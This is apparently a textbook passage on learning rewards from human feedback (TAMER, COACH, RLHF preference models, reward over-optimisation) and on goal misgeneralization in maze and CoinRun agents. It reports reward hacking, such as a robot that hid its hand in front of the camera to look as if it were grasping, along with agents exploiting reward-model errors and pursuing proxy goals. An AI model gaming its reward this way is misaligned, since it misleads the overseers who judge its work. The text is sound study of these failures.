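The numbers θ determine the policy, and π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took. Changing θ in the direction ∇π(s, a) makes that action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps the updates from favoring actions just because the agent takes them more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the agent converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

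TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer starts giving less praise. TAMER predicts the size of the trainer's reward. Suppose a TAMER agent predicts a reward of 5 for standing still because the trainer previously pressed the plus key many times in a row. If the trainer now presses it only once, the update rule from the previous section lowers the prediction to 4.2, so the agent becomes less inclined to stand still even though it was praised for doing so. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot, which rolled forward after a reward for staying put. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

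The researchers used COACH to train the robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer taught by combining simpler behaviours. One of the researchers did all the training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

People's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly, either. If it did, the people whose dog repeated the slow route would have given zero, but they punished it. In the garden, praise would have disappeared after seven perfect days, but it fell only to about 0.4. Praise wouldn't have fallen at all if people always judged a move the same way, so real teachers seem to do something in between.

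### When the teacher is mistaken

All these methods assume that the trainer knows where each move leads. Someone who thinks safe ground is slippery will criticise a good route, and the agent may conclude that the person dislikes the route itself.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang tested how beliefs of this kind affect feedback. They asked 211 people to help plan routes for Elfie, an elf who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. Each participant was randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't correct their beliefs by watching what happened.

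Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to better places, and placing obstacles that made Elfie stop and replan. The researchers scored how closely the results matched the best routes for slippery ground, which keep away from the holes, compared with the best routes for stable ground.

People who had read that the ground was stable thought Elfie was less likely to slip, and their feedback favoured routes nearer the holes. In total, the instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation. The beliefs that the researchers measured accounted for 0.46 standard deviations of this shift, a little under half. The researchers found no clear difference between the three kinds of feedback, so a designer can't expect to avoid the problem by switching between them.

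The instructions produced the rest of the effect in other ways. For example, some participants may have planned the kind of route they thought the instructions called for. Shaheen and colleagues assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs, so the link from belief to feedback is less certain than the overall effect. Because they gave people a belief, the trial doesn't show how often trainers are mistaken in practice.

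The loose floor panel in the maze shows why an agent would find such mistakes hard to detect. Suppose someone has repaired the panel, but the trainer doesn't know and presses minus whenever the robot heads towards it. The trainer would press the same key if the panel were sound but the top row had wet paint on it. If both explanations predict the same presses equally well, then by Bayes' rule no number of presses will change their relative probabilities.

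Policy shaping allows for errors in the labels, but it treats them as independent. With C = 0.7, ten labels of "wrong" for a move raise the agent's estimate of the probability that the move is bad to 99.98%, even if all ten come from the same false belief about the panel. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once is more likely to misjudge it again.

An agent could instead estimate what the trainer wants and what the trainer believes at the same time. Shaheen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gong and Zhang did this and found that an agent can infer the opposite of a person's real preferences if it ignores that person's mistaken beliefs. But the agent often can't separate the two from feedback alone, so it needs other evidence. For example, it could see how the trainer responds on a floor with no panel, or ask why the top row is bad.

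The robot could also correct the trainer. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a learner that corrects a related mistake, a teacher's misjudgment of what the learner already knows. The learner normally makes one statement, chosen to help it gain information. If the teacher's behaviour suggests a false belief about the learner's knowledge, and the gap is large enough to justify an interruption, the learner also states what it knows. Similarly, the robot could report that the panel has new screws.

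Letting the trainer watch the robot might not be enough. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may always stop an agent before it takes the step that would show the ground is safe.

The agent may also be mistaken. The painters' maze had no sensor for wet paint, so an agent that dismissed the trainer's objections as errors would have walked through it. Until the trainer and the agent settle their disagreement, the agent should weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. Under the earlier reward of +50 at the exit and −1 per step, the short route was worth taking only at a risk below 2.9%. An agent that is 95% sure of the repair still faces a 5% risk, so it should report the repair to the trainer and take the detour.

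## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

A trainer with a plus key and a minus key has to keep watching while the agent learns. That works in a small maze, but an agent that learns a video game from scratch may need thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of what the agent did. They trained the agent with a reward model fitted to those judgements, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

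People in these experiments compared two pieces of the agent's behaviour instead of scoring it, because the researchers found that people compare much more consistently than they score.

### From a comparison to a reward

The method repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's predictions as its rewards.
2. The software takes pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair.
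3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The steps run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the agent learns.

To fit the model, the software needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Let R̂(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = e^R̂(A) / [e^R̂(A) + e^R̂(B)] = 1 / (1 + e^−[R̂(A) − R̂(B)])

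This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. The probability that a person prefers A is 50% if the sums are equal and 88% if A's sum is higher by 2. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

The software then changes the predicted rewards to reduce the *loss*. For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made.

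Suppose the reward model for the maze with the painters stores one number for each cell the agent enters. It currently predicts 0.2 for each of the painters' three cells and 0.1 for each cell of the bottom row. Clip A shows the agent walking through the painters' cells, and clip B shows it taking three steps along the bottom row. The predicted rewards add up to 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so the model gives B a 43% chance of being preferred. The person chooses B. The software then raises each reward in B, and lowers each reward in A, by a step size times the probability that the model gave to A. With a step size of 0.5, each reward changes by 0.5 × 0.574 = 0.287.

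| | Before the comparison | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, each painters' cell | 0.2 | −0.087 |
| Predicted reward, each bottom-row cell | 0.1 | 0.387 |
| Probability that the person prefers B | 43% | 81% |
| Loss | 0.85 | 0.22 |

The person never mentioned paint and may have disliked clip A for some other reason, but the software would have made the same change either way. In larger tasks the reward model is a neural network, so one comparison also changes its predictions for situations similar to those in the clips.

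Christiano and colleagues adjusted this basic scheme. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

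### What a few hours of feedback achieved

On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games they used 5,500 comparisons per game, with mixed results. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. The evaluators tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, which worked like a shaping reward.

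A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment with human feedback required between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for an Atari run would cost about $25.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour. The researchers gave these comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show how well an outsider would have done.

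OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, describes a failure that became well known. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers responded by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. Fitting the reward function more closely to the comparisons would not have helped, because the evaluators had preferred clips that looked like a grasp.

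### What a preference expresses

The formula above assumes that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this leaves out where the clip begins and ends. They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour:

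regret(clip) = V*(start) − [R(clip) + V*(end)]

V* is the value of a state under the best policy, and R(clip) is the partial return. The probability of a preference has the same form as before, but with lower regret counting in a clip's favour:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[regret(B) − regret(A)])

The two formulas give different results even for simple clips. Suppose the reward in the maze is −1 per step with γ = 1, and the agent starts on the top row, seven steps from the exit. In one clip it takes two steps right, and in the other it takes two steps left.

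| | Two steps right | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Steps to the exit at the end | 5 | 9 |
| Regret | −7 − (−2 − 5) = 0 | −7 − (−2 − 9) = 4 |
| Chance of being preferred, partial-return model | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being preferred, regret model | 98% | 2% |

Most people would surely choose the clip in which the agent heads for the exit. Knox and colleagues give another example in which partial return favours the wrong clip. In one clip, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while in the other, a car scrapes along a wall as it escapes a crash. The first car has lost no reward so far, so its partial return is higher.

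Regret resembles the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain why trainers' feedback changes, except that regret compares a move with the best the agent could do rather than with what the agent does now.

The two models also treat luck differently. Where moves have random results, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of the decisions, so a bad gamble that succeeds still has high regret. In the maze with the loose floor panel, someone who judges only outcomes would rank a safe crossing above the detour, and the detour above a broken robot. That ranking is the same whether the person would accept a 1% or a 30% risk of breakage. If people always gave this ranking without error, the agent could not learn whether to cross from any number of comparisons. People's inconsistency helps, because how often they choose each clip gives information about how large the difference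 between them is.

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to test which formula better describes people's preferences. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while coins, roadblocks and brick surfaces changed the reward for each step. Participants learned the rewards as amounts of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared pairs of clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

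The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person actually made, and the partial return model about 54%. The regret model fits better, but neither predicts individual choices well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

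The researchers then trained agents on the preferences. Both formulas produced nearly optimal agents with large shares of the data, but regret did so more often with smaller shares. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to improve the results for partial return. Without that part, the agents trained using partial return did worse than random movement.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which a beginner at the task may not be able to do. It also requires computing the best possible return under every reward function the software evaluates, which Knox and colleagues could only approximate.

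Another approach is to influence people to follow a chosen preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways of doing this: showing people the quantities the model uses, training them, and rewording the question. Showing the quantities requires knowing the true reward, so it serves only as a proof of concept. Rewording had significant effects only for certain preference models in certain settings. The choice of preference model matters less for most language models, because their training usually treats each reply as a single decision.

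### Comparisons that don't fix the sign of a step

Partial return has another weakness in any task that ends at a goal. Adding a constant to every reward changes the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. Comparisons of three-step clips inside the maze therefore can't distinguish a penalty of 1 per step from a bonus of 0.1. That bonus is the sign error that earlier kept the agent from leaving. Knox and colleagues saw this problem in their own grids, where partial return performed "catastrophically poorly" until they added a fix.

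The fix is to let clips run past the end of the episode, with a reward of zero for every step after the exit. Suppose one clip shows the agent leaving on its first step, followed by two steps in which nothing happens, and the other shows three steps inside the maze. The rewards sum to −1 and −3 with the penalty, so a person should prefer the clip that reaches the exit, but they sum to 0.1 and 0.3 with the bonus, so a person should prefer the other clip. The person's choice is therefore evidence about the sign of the per-step reward.

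Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing episode endings from their tasks, though the reason they gave was that ending an episode when a robot falls over already tells the agent something about the task.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If regret better describes how people choose, most software has been using the wrong formula. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that in that case the number the software fits to each move estimates the *optimal advantage* instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is the move's regret with a minus sign, so it is zero for the best move and negative for any worse one. In the maze with a reward of −1 per step, a step along the short route has an advantage of 0. A step back has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one step and adds another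 to the remaining distance.

An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still learns the right route, because its highest possible total is zero and it reaches that only by making the best move every time. It can also learn quickly, because the numbers are the same rewards that shaping with a perfect potential would produce. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial-return formula has worked so well in practice. But the training is unnecessary, since the agent could simply take the move with the highest number.

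The mistake becomes harmful when the estimates are slightly off. If every estimate in the maze is 1.1 too high, the step forward is worth 1.1 and the step back −0.9.

- An agent that picks the highest number in each cell still walks to the exit, because 1.1 is more than −0.9.
- An agent that adds the numbers up as rewards gains 0.2 each time it steps forward and back, so with no discounting or time limit it never leaves.

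This is another positive reward cycle, caused here by an estimation error rather than too much praise. Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with software generating the preferences. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best available loop correctly predicted which use would do better. Letting clips run past the exit brought the best number in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

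### Low error and high regret

Even with the right formula and honest comparisons, a reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a bad agent. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) calls this an *error–regret mismatch*, where regret is how much less return the trained agent gets than the best policy.

As a simple example, the true reward in the maze is −1 per step, and the learned model is right everywhere except in the bottom-left corner, where it predicts +1. If one step in 1,000 of the test data ends in that corner, the model's average error is only 0.002. But an agent trained on the model walks to the corner and pushes against the wall until the 100-step limit. The model predicts a return of 90 for this behavior, but the true return is −100, compared with −10 for the short route.

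The test data came from agents that rarely visited the corner, but training then produced an agent that spends nearly all its time there. The paper proves that a low enough test error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. In the maze, a designer who required an average error below 0.002 would reject this model but accept one with the same mistake in a cell that appeared once in 10,000 steps.

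### Fresh comparisons

One remedy is to keep asking for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes. Once the agent starts pushing against the corner, the evaluators will see clips of it and can object.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents in the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they played the same rally over and over. The early clips had captured only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

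That protects the agent in training, but it doesn't necessarily produce a good reward function. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze the finished reward models and used each one to train new agents from scratch. They call it a *relearning failure* when the new agent does badly although the original one did well.

McKinney and colleagues produced such failures with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using software in place of human evaluators. With the number of comparisons held fixed, more training between rounds of comparisons made the original agents run better but the new agents do worse. With eight million training steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with one million they also showed bad and mediocre running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward models from the longer runs had too few examples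 of bad running to guide a new agent. The effect didn't appear in their small grids, so it may depend on the task.

One of those grids had an inner and an outer room, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom went outside, so the comparisons included little information about the outer room, and some reward models predicted high rewards there by accident. New agents trained on a single model performed inconsistently, and many earned almost no reward. When the researchers averaged the predictions of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The models made different errors, so averaging reduced the false rewards.

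A designer who only needs one working agent can keep it and throw the reward model away. Relearning failures matter when someone wants to reuse the reward model, for example to train a stronger agent or a different type of robot. Relearning is also a useful test of the reward model, because a designer can run it without knowing where the model is wrong.

### Over-optimisation and its limits

An agent can also do worse the longer it trains on the same reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers ranked by the large model's scores, then optimised language models against the smaller models.

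They used the *KL divergence* to measure how far this moved the language model from its starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the choices the new policy makes. If an agent used to take each of two routes half the time and now always takes one of them, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

One way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. With n = 1,000, the divergence is about 5.9. If d is the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score followed

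R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score rises until d = 2.5 and is back at its starting level by d = 5. The predicted score meanwhile goes on rising. The researchers had fitted the curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

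Simple random error can't explain the fall. If the predicted score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of predicted score would still add half a point of true score on average, so the true score would rise more slowly than predicted but wouldn't fall. The reward models must have had more harmful errors, which the optimisation found.

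Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

How much more data helps is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They proved a ceiling on the improvement in true reward for a simplified setting in which the rewards of possible answers are normally distributed:

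gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9σ, and increasing K beyond 7.6 doesn't raise that limit. With a thousand times as many comparisons, the limit rises only to 5.4σ.

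Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of by people. The best true score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, although for the smallest reward models a curve in log M fitted about equally well. The practical advice is to let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, so its limits don't apply to gains from collecting new comparisons during training.

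Developers often limit divergence by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Keeping divergence small does not guarantee good behaviour, because a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that error–regret mismatches can persist under such penalties.

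### Feedback in words

A choice between two clips gives the software at most one bit of information. A written comment can also explain the choice, such as why a person rejected the walk through the painters' cells. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) let people write comments and used a language model, GPT-4o, to turn each comment into labels for particular states.

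In their main experiment, 26 people taught an agent to follow a hidden path across a grid with landmarks such as a clock and a couch. The software initially gave each cell a 50% chance of being on the path. A comment such as "go above the clock" added a positive label to the cell above the clock and raised that cell's probability to 75%. The agent then took the route with the highest total, and the person commented again.

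| Feedback, four rounds | Agents that followed the path exactly |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two routes | 0% |
| Comments, no instructions | 0% |
| Comments, with instructions | 25.5% |
| True label for every cell visited | 25.0% |

After one round, agents that learned from comments with instructions had smaller errors than agents that received the true labels. The true labels covered only cells the agent had visited, while people could mention cells it hadn't reached yet.

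Without instructions, people wrote feedback such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the language model had no information about the path or the star. Two paragraphs of instructions to refer to landmarks and step numbers, and not to earlier attempts, fixed much of this. Even then, only 70.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7% for labels derived from comparisons.

Four rounds is also very few for a method that gets one bit per round. Christiano and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of comparisons. In a simulated robot-arm task, ten comments located the target more precisely than ten comparisons did. But the researchers had to write new instructions for the language model in each environment, and it could still misinterpret a comment.

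## When the reward is right and the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is right. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward only for reaching the cheese, which is what its designer wants. If the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze, a mouse that goes to the corner earns as much as one that goes to the cheese, so the mouse can't learn the difference from the reward. The designer can't tell which goal the mouse learned until someone moves the cheese.

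Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, so its reward falls. With a faulty reward, such as a plain bonus for progress, bad behaviour earns a high reward instead.

### The mouse and the cheese

If someone moved the exit of the seven-by-seven maze, the Q-learning agent would also walk to the old exit. But its state contains only the cell it is in, so it has no information about where the exit is. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks that received a picture of the whole maze, including the cheese. A program generated many different mazes, so the mouse couldn't succeed by memorising one route.

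In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers later placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and navigated competently to the corner.

The researchers also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly in a region at the top right, which they enlarged step by step. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the improvement was gradual, and the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because with a larger region, a mouse that goes to the corner will sometimes miss the cheese even in training.

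The same thing happened in CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

"Run to the right" and "run to the end wall" would both explain this behavior. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The training method uses two learned functions, one to choose actions and one to estimate the reward still to come. The reward estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall, so the two functions had learned different wrong goals. Someone who had inspected only the estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

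### Intended and behavioural objectives

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the *intended objective*, and the reward the agent appears to maximise its *behavioural objective*. In the cheese maze, the intended objective is to reach the cheese and the behavioural objective is to reach the corner.

To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes in the new conditions. Under the first, it is an *agent* that pursues some reward function R. Under the second, it is a *device* that follows some fixed rule d with no goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is

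p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) P(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) P(d)

where P(R) and P(d) are the probabilities of each reward function and each rule before anyone has seen the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low in the new conditions and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

The researchers used a small grid to test their calculation of the probability that a policy is an agent. The probability was 99.99% for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and 6.7% for a policy that had memorised a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. The second policy had lost the ability to do anything useful, which is a failure of capability rather than a wrong goal.

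The definition is hard to use outside small grids. Someone has to choose the initial probabilities, and the sums soon become too large to compute. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new conditions. The paper counts a system as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to pursue that goal. The Q-learning agent doesn't meet this requirement, because no amount of tuning would let it follow an exit it can't detect.

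Their version also covers systems trained without rewards. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" before it answered. It had learned to ask at least one question, which fitted every example.

### When to expect a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

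1. The training conditions are varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and simply fails in new conditions.
2. Some other goal, called a *proxy*, goes together with the intended one in training but comes apart from it later.

Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so a designer can't use them to predict whether the failure will happen. That depends on which goal the agent learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal, or that let the agent succeed more often.

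In a keys-and-chests maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

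### Colour, shape and luck

Features other than position can also mislead an agent. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). The training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer intended.

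In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and traced their apparent preference for colour over shape to how they receive the picture. Each agent receives it as separate grids of red, green and blue values. Because a screen makes yellow from red and green, the agent can find a yellow line by using only the red grid or only the green one.

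The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. An agent that relied on the green grid would see no difference between a green line and the yellow one from training. Which grid an agent relied on seemed arbitrary, and it explained about half of the variation in the preference for the gem over the red line.

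Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who tests one trained agent therefore can't be sure that training another the same way would produce the same goal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, the opposite of what the gem result suggests. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score, like a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing.

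Most of these agents had learned two goals, one after the other. After the second stage of training, they were still somewhat drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new features. So a designer who discovers that an agent has learned the wrong goal may not completely remove it by continuing training with better mazes.

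### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of the cheese-maze networks. During its training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right.

They first ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so this network hadn't simply learned to go to the corner. The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese, using three distances measured in each maze, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for walking distance. The mouse seemed to respond to cheese that was nearby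 in the picture, even with walls in between.

They then looked for information about the cheese's position in the network's internal activity. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids, or *channels*, each with 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked where the cheese was.

The researchers tested whether the network used these 11 channels by replacing their values with values recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, although they also carry some other information.

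When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese's location too.

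The researchers also recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. The researchers could push the mouse towards one goal or the other without retraining the network, but they couldn't always predict which edits would work.

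### More varied mazes

The simplest remedy is to include training mazes in which the two goals call for different behavior. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped more.

Moving the cheese in 2% of the training mazes isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of the cheese maze, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. In another version, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of mazes was enough.

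Training also needs the right kind of variety. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a grid where they earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced a grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

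To use this remedy, the designer must know or guess which features occur together in training and be able to build mazes that separate them. A designer who never thought about the corner could add any number of new wall layouts without fixing the problem.

### Training where the agent falls shortest

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to automatically find mazes that reveal when an agent has learned the wrong goal. The method uses the agent's regret in each maze, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible return.

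Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and reaching it earns a reward of 1, with no discounting. The table compares a mouse that always goes to the cheese with one that always goes to the corner.

| Mazes | Return, goes to cheese | Return, goes to corner | Regret, goes to corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
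| Average if half the mazes have cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training optimizes the average return, and a mouse whose average has reached 0.99 has almost nothing left to gain. But a program that searches for the mazes with the greatest regret will pick the one where the cheese is somewhere else, and can keep training the mouse on it until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

The researchers proved two theorems about this, assuming that training always stops within a small distance ε of the best possible result. If the share of revealing mazes is no greater than ε, training for the highest average return can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. Training to minimise the greatest regret prevents this, because the agent's return will be within ε of the best possible in any mix of mazes that the program could have chosen.

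Real methods only approximate this. One keeps a list of mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on those. A more advanced one also makes small random changes to the mazes on the list. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the mazes were revealing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The more advanced method worked in all three test environments with as few as one revealing maze in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best return for every maze.

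Normally a program has to estimate that number from experience, for example by using the highest return the agent has had in the maze. If the mouse has never reached the cheese there, the highest return is 0, so the mouse's regret also appears to be 0 and the program drops the maze. Errors like this were serious in a keys-and-chests environment, where the advanced method with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training.

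The designer doesn't have to know about the corner or say which mazes are revealing. But the methods failed when the supply contained no such mazes and the random changes couldn't produce any. The reward also has to be correct in these unusual mazes, which the designer may never have considered.

### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to look for the problem and help correct it. They stopped the mouse's training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave the model 300 of the mouse's runs. When they asked how the mouse might fail in other settings, 80% of the model's answers included the point that the mouse couldn't tell the cheese from its location.

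The researchers then ran the mouse, without training it, in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The language model compared pairs of these runs, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices, using the method from the previous section. For the last third of training, the mouse returned to the original mazes and learned from the reward model.

This improved the mouse's performance with randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten training region sizes, with the largest improvement at size 4. For the other three sizes, the mouse did about as well as one trained only on the ordinary reward. One of these was size 1, where even a perfect reward model would have made no difference because the cheese was in the corner of every training maze.

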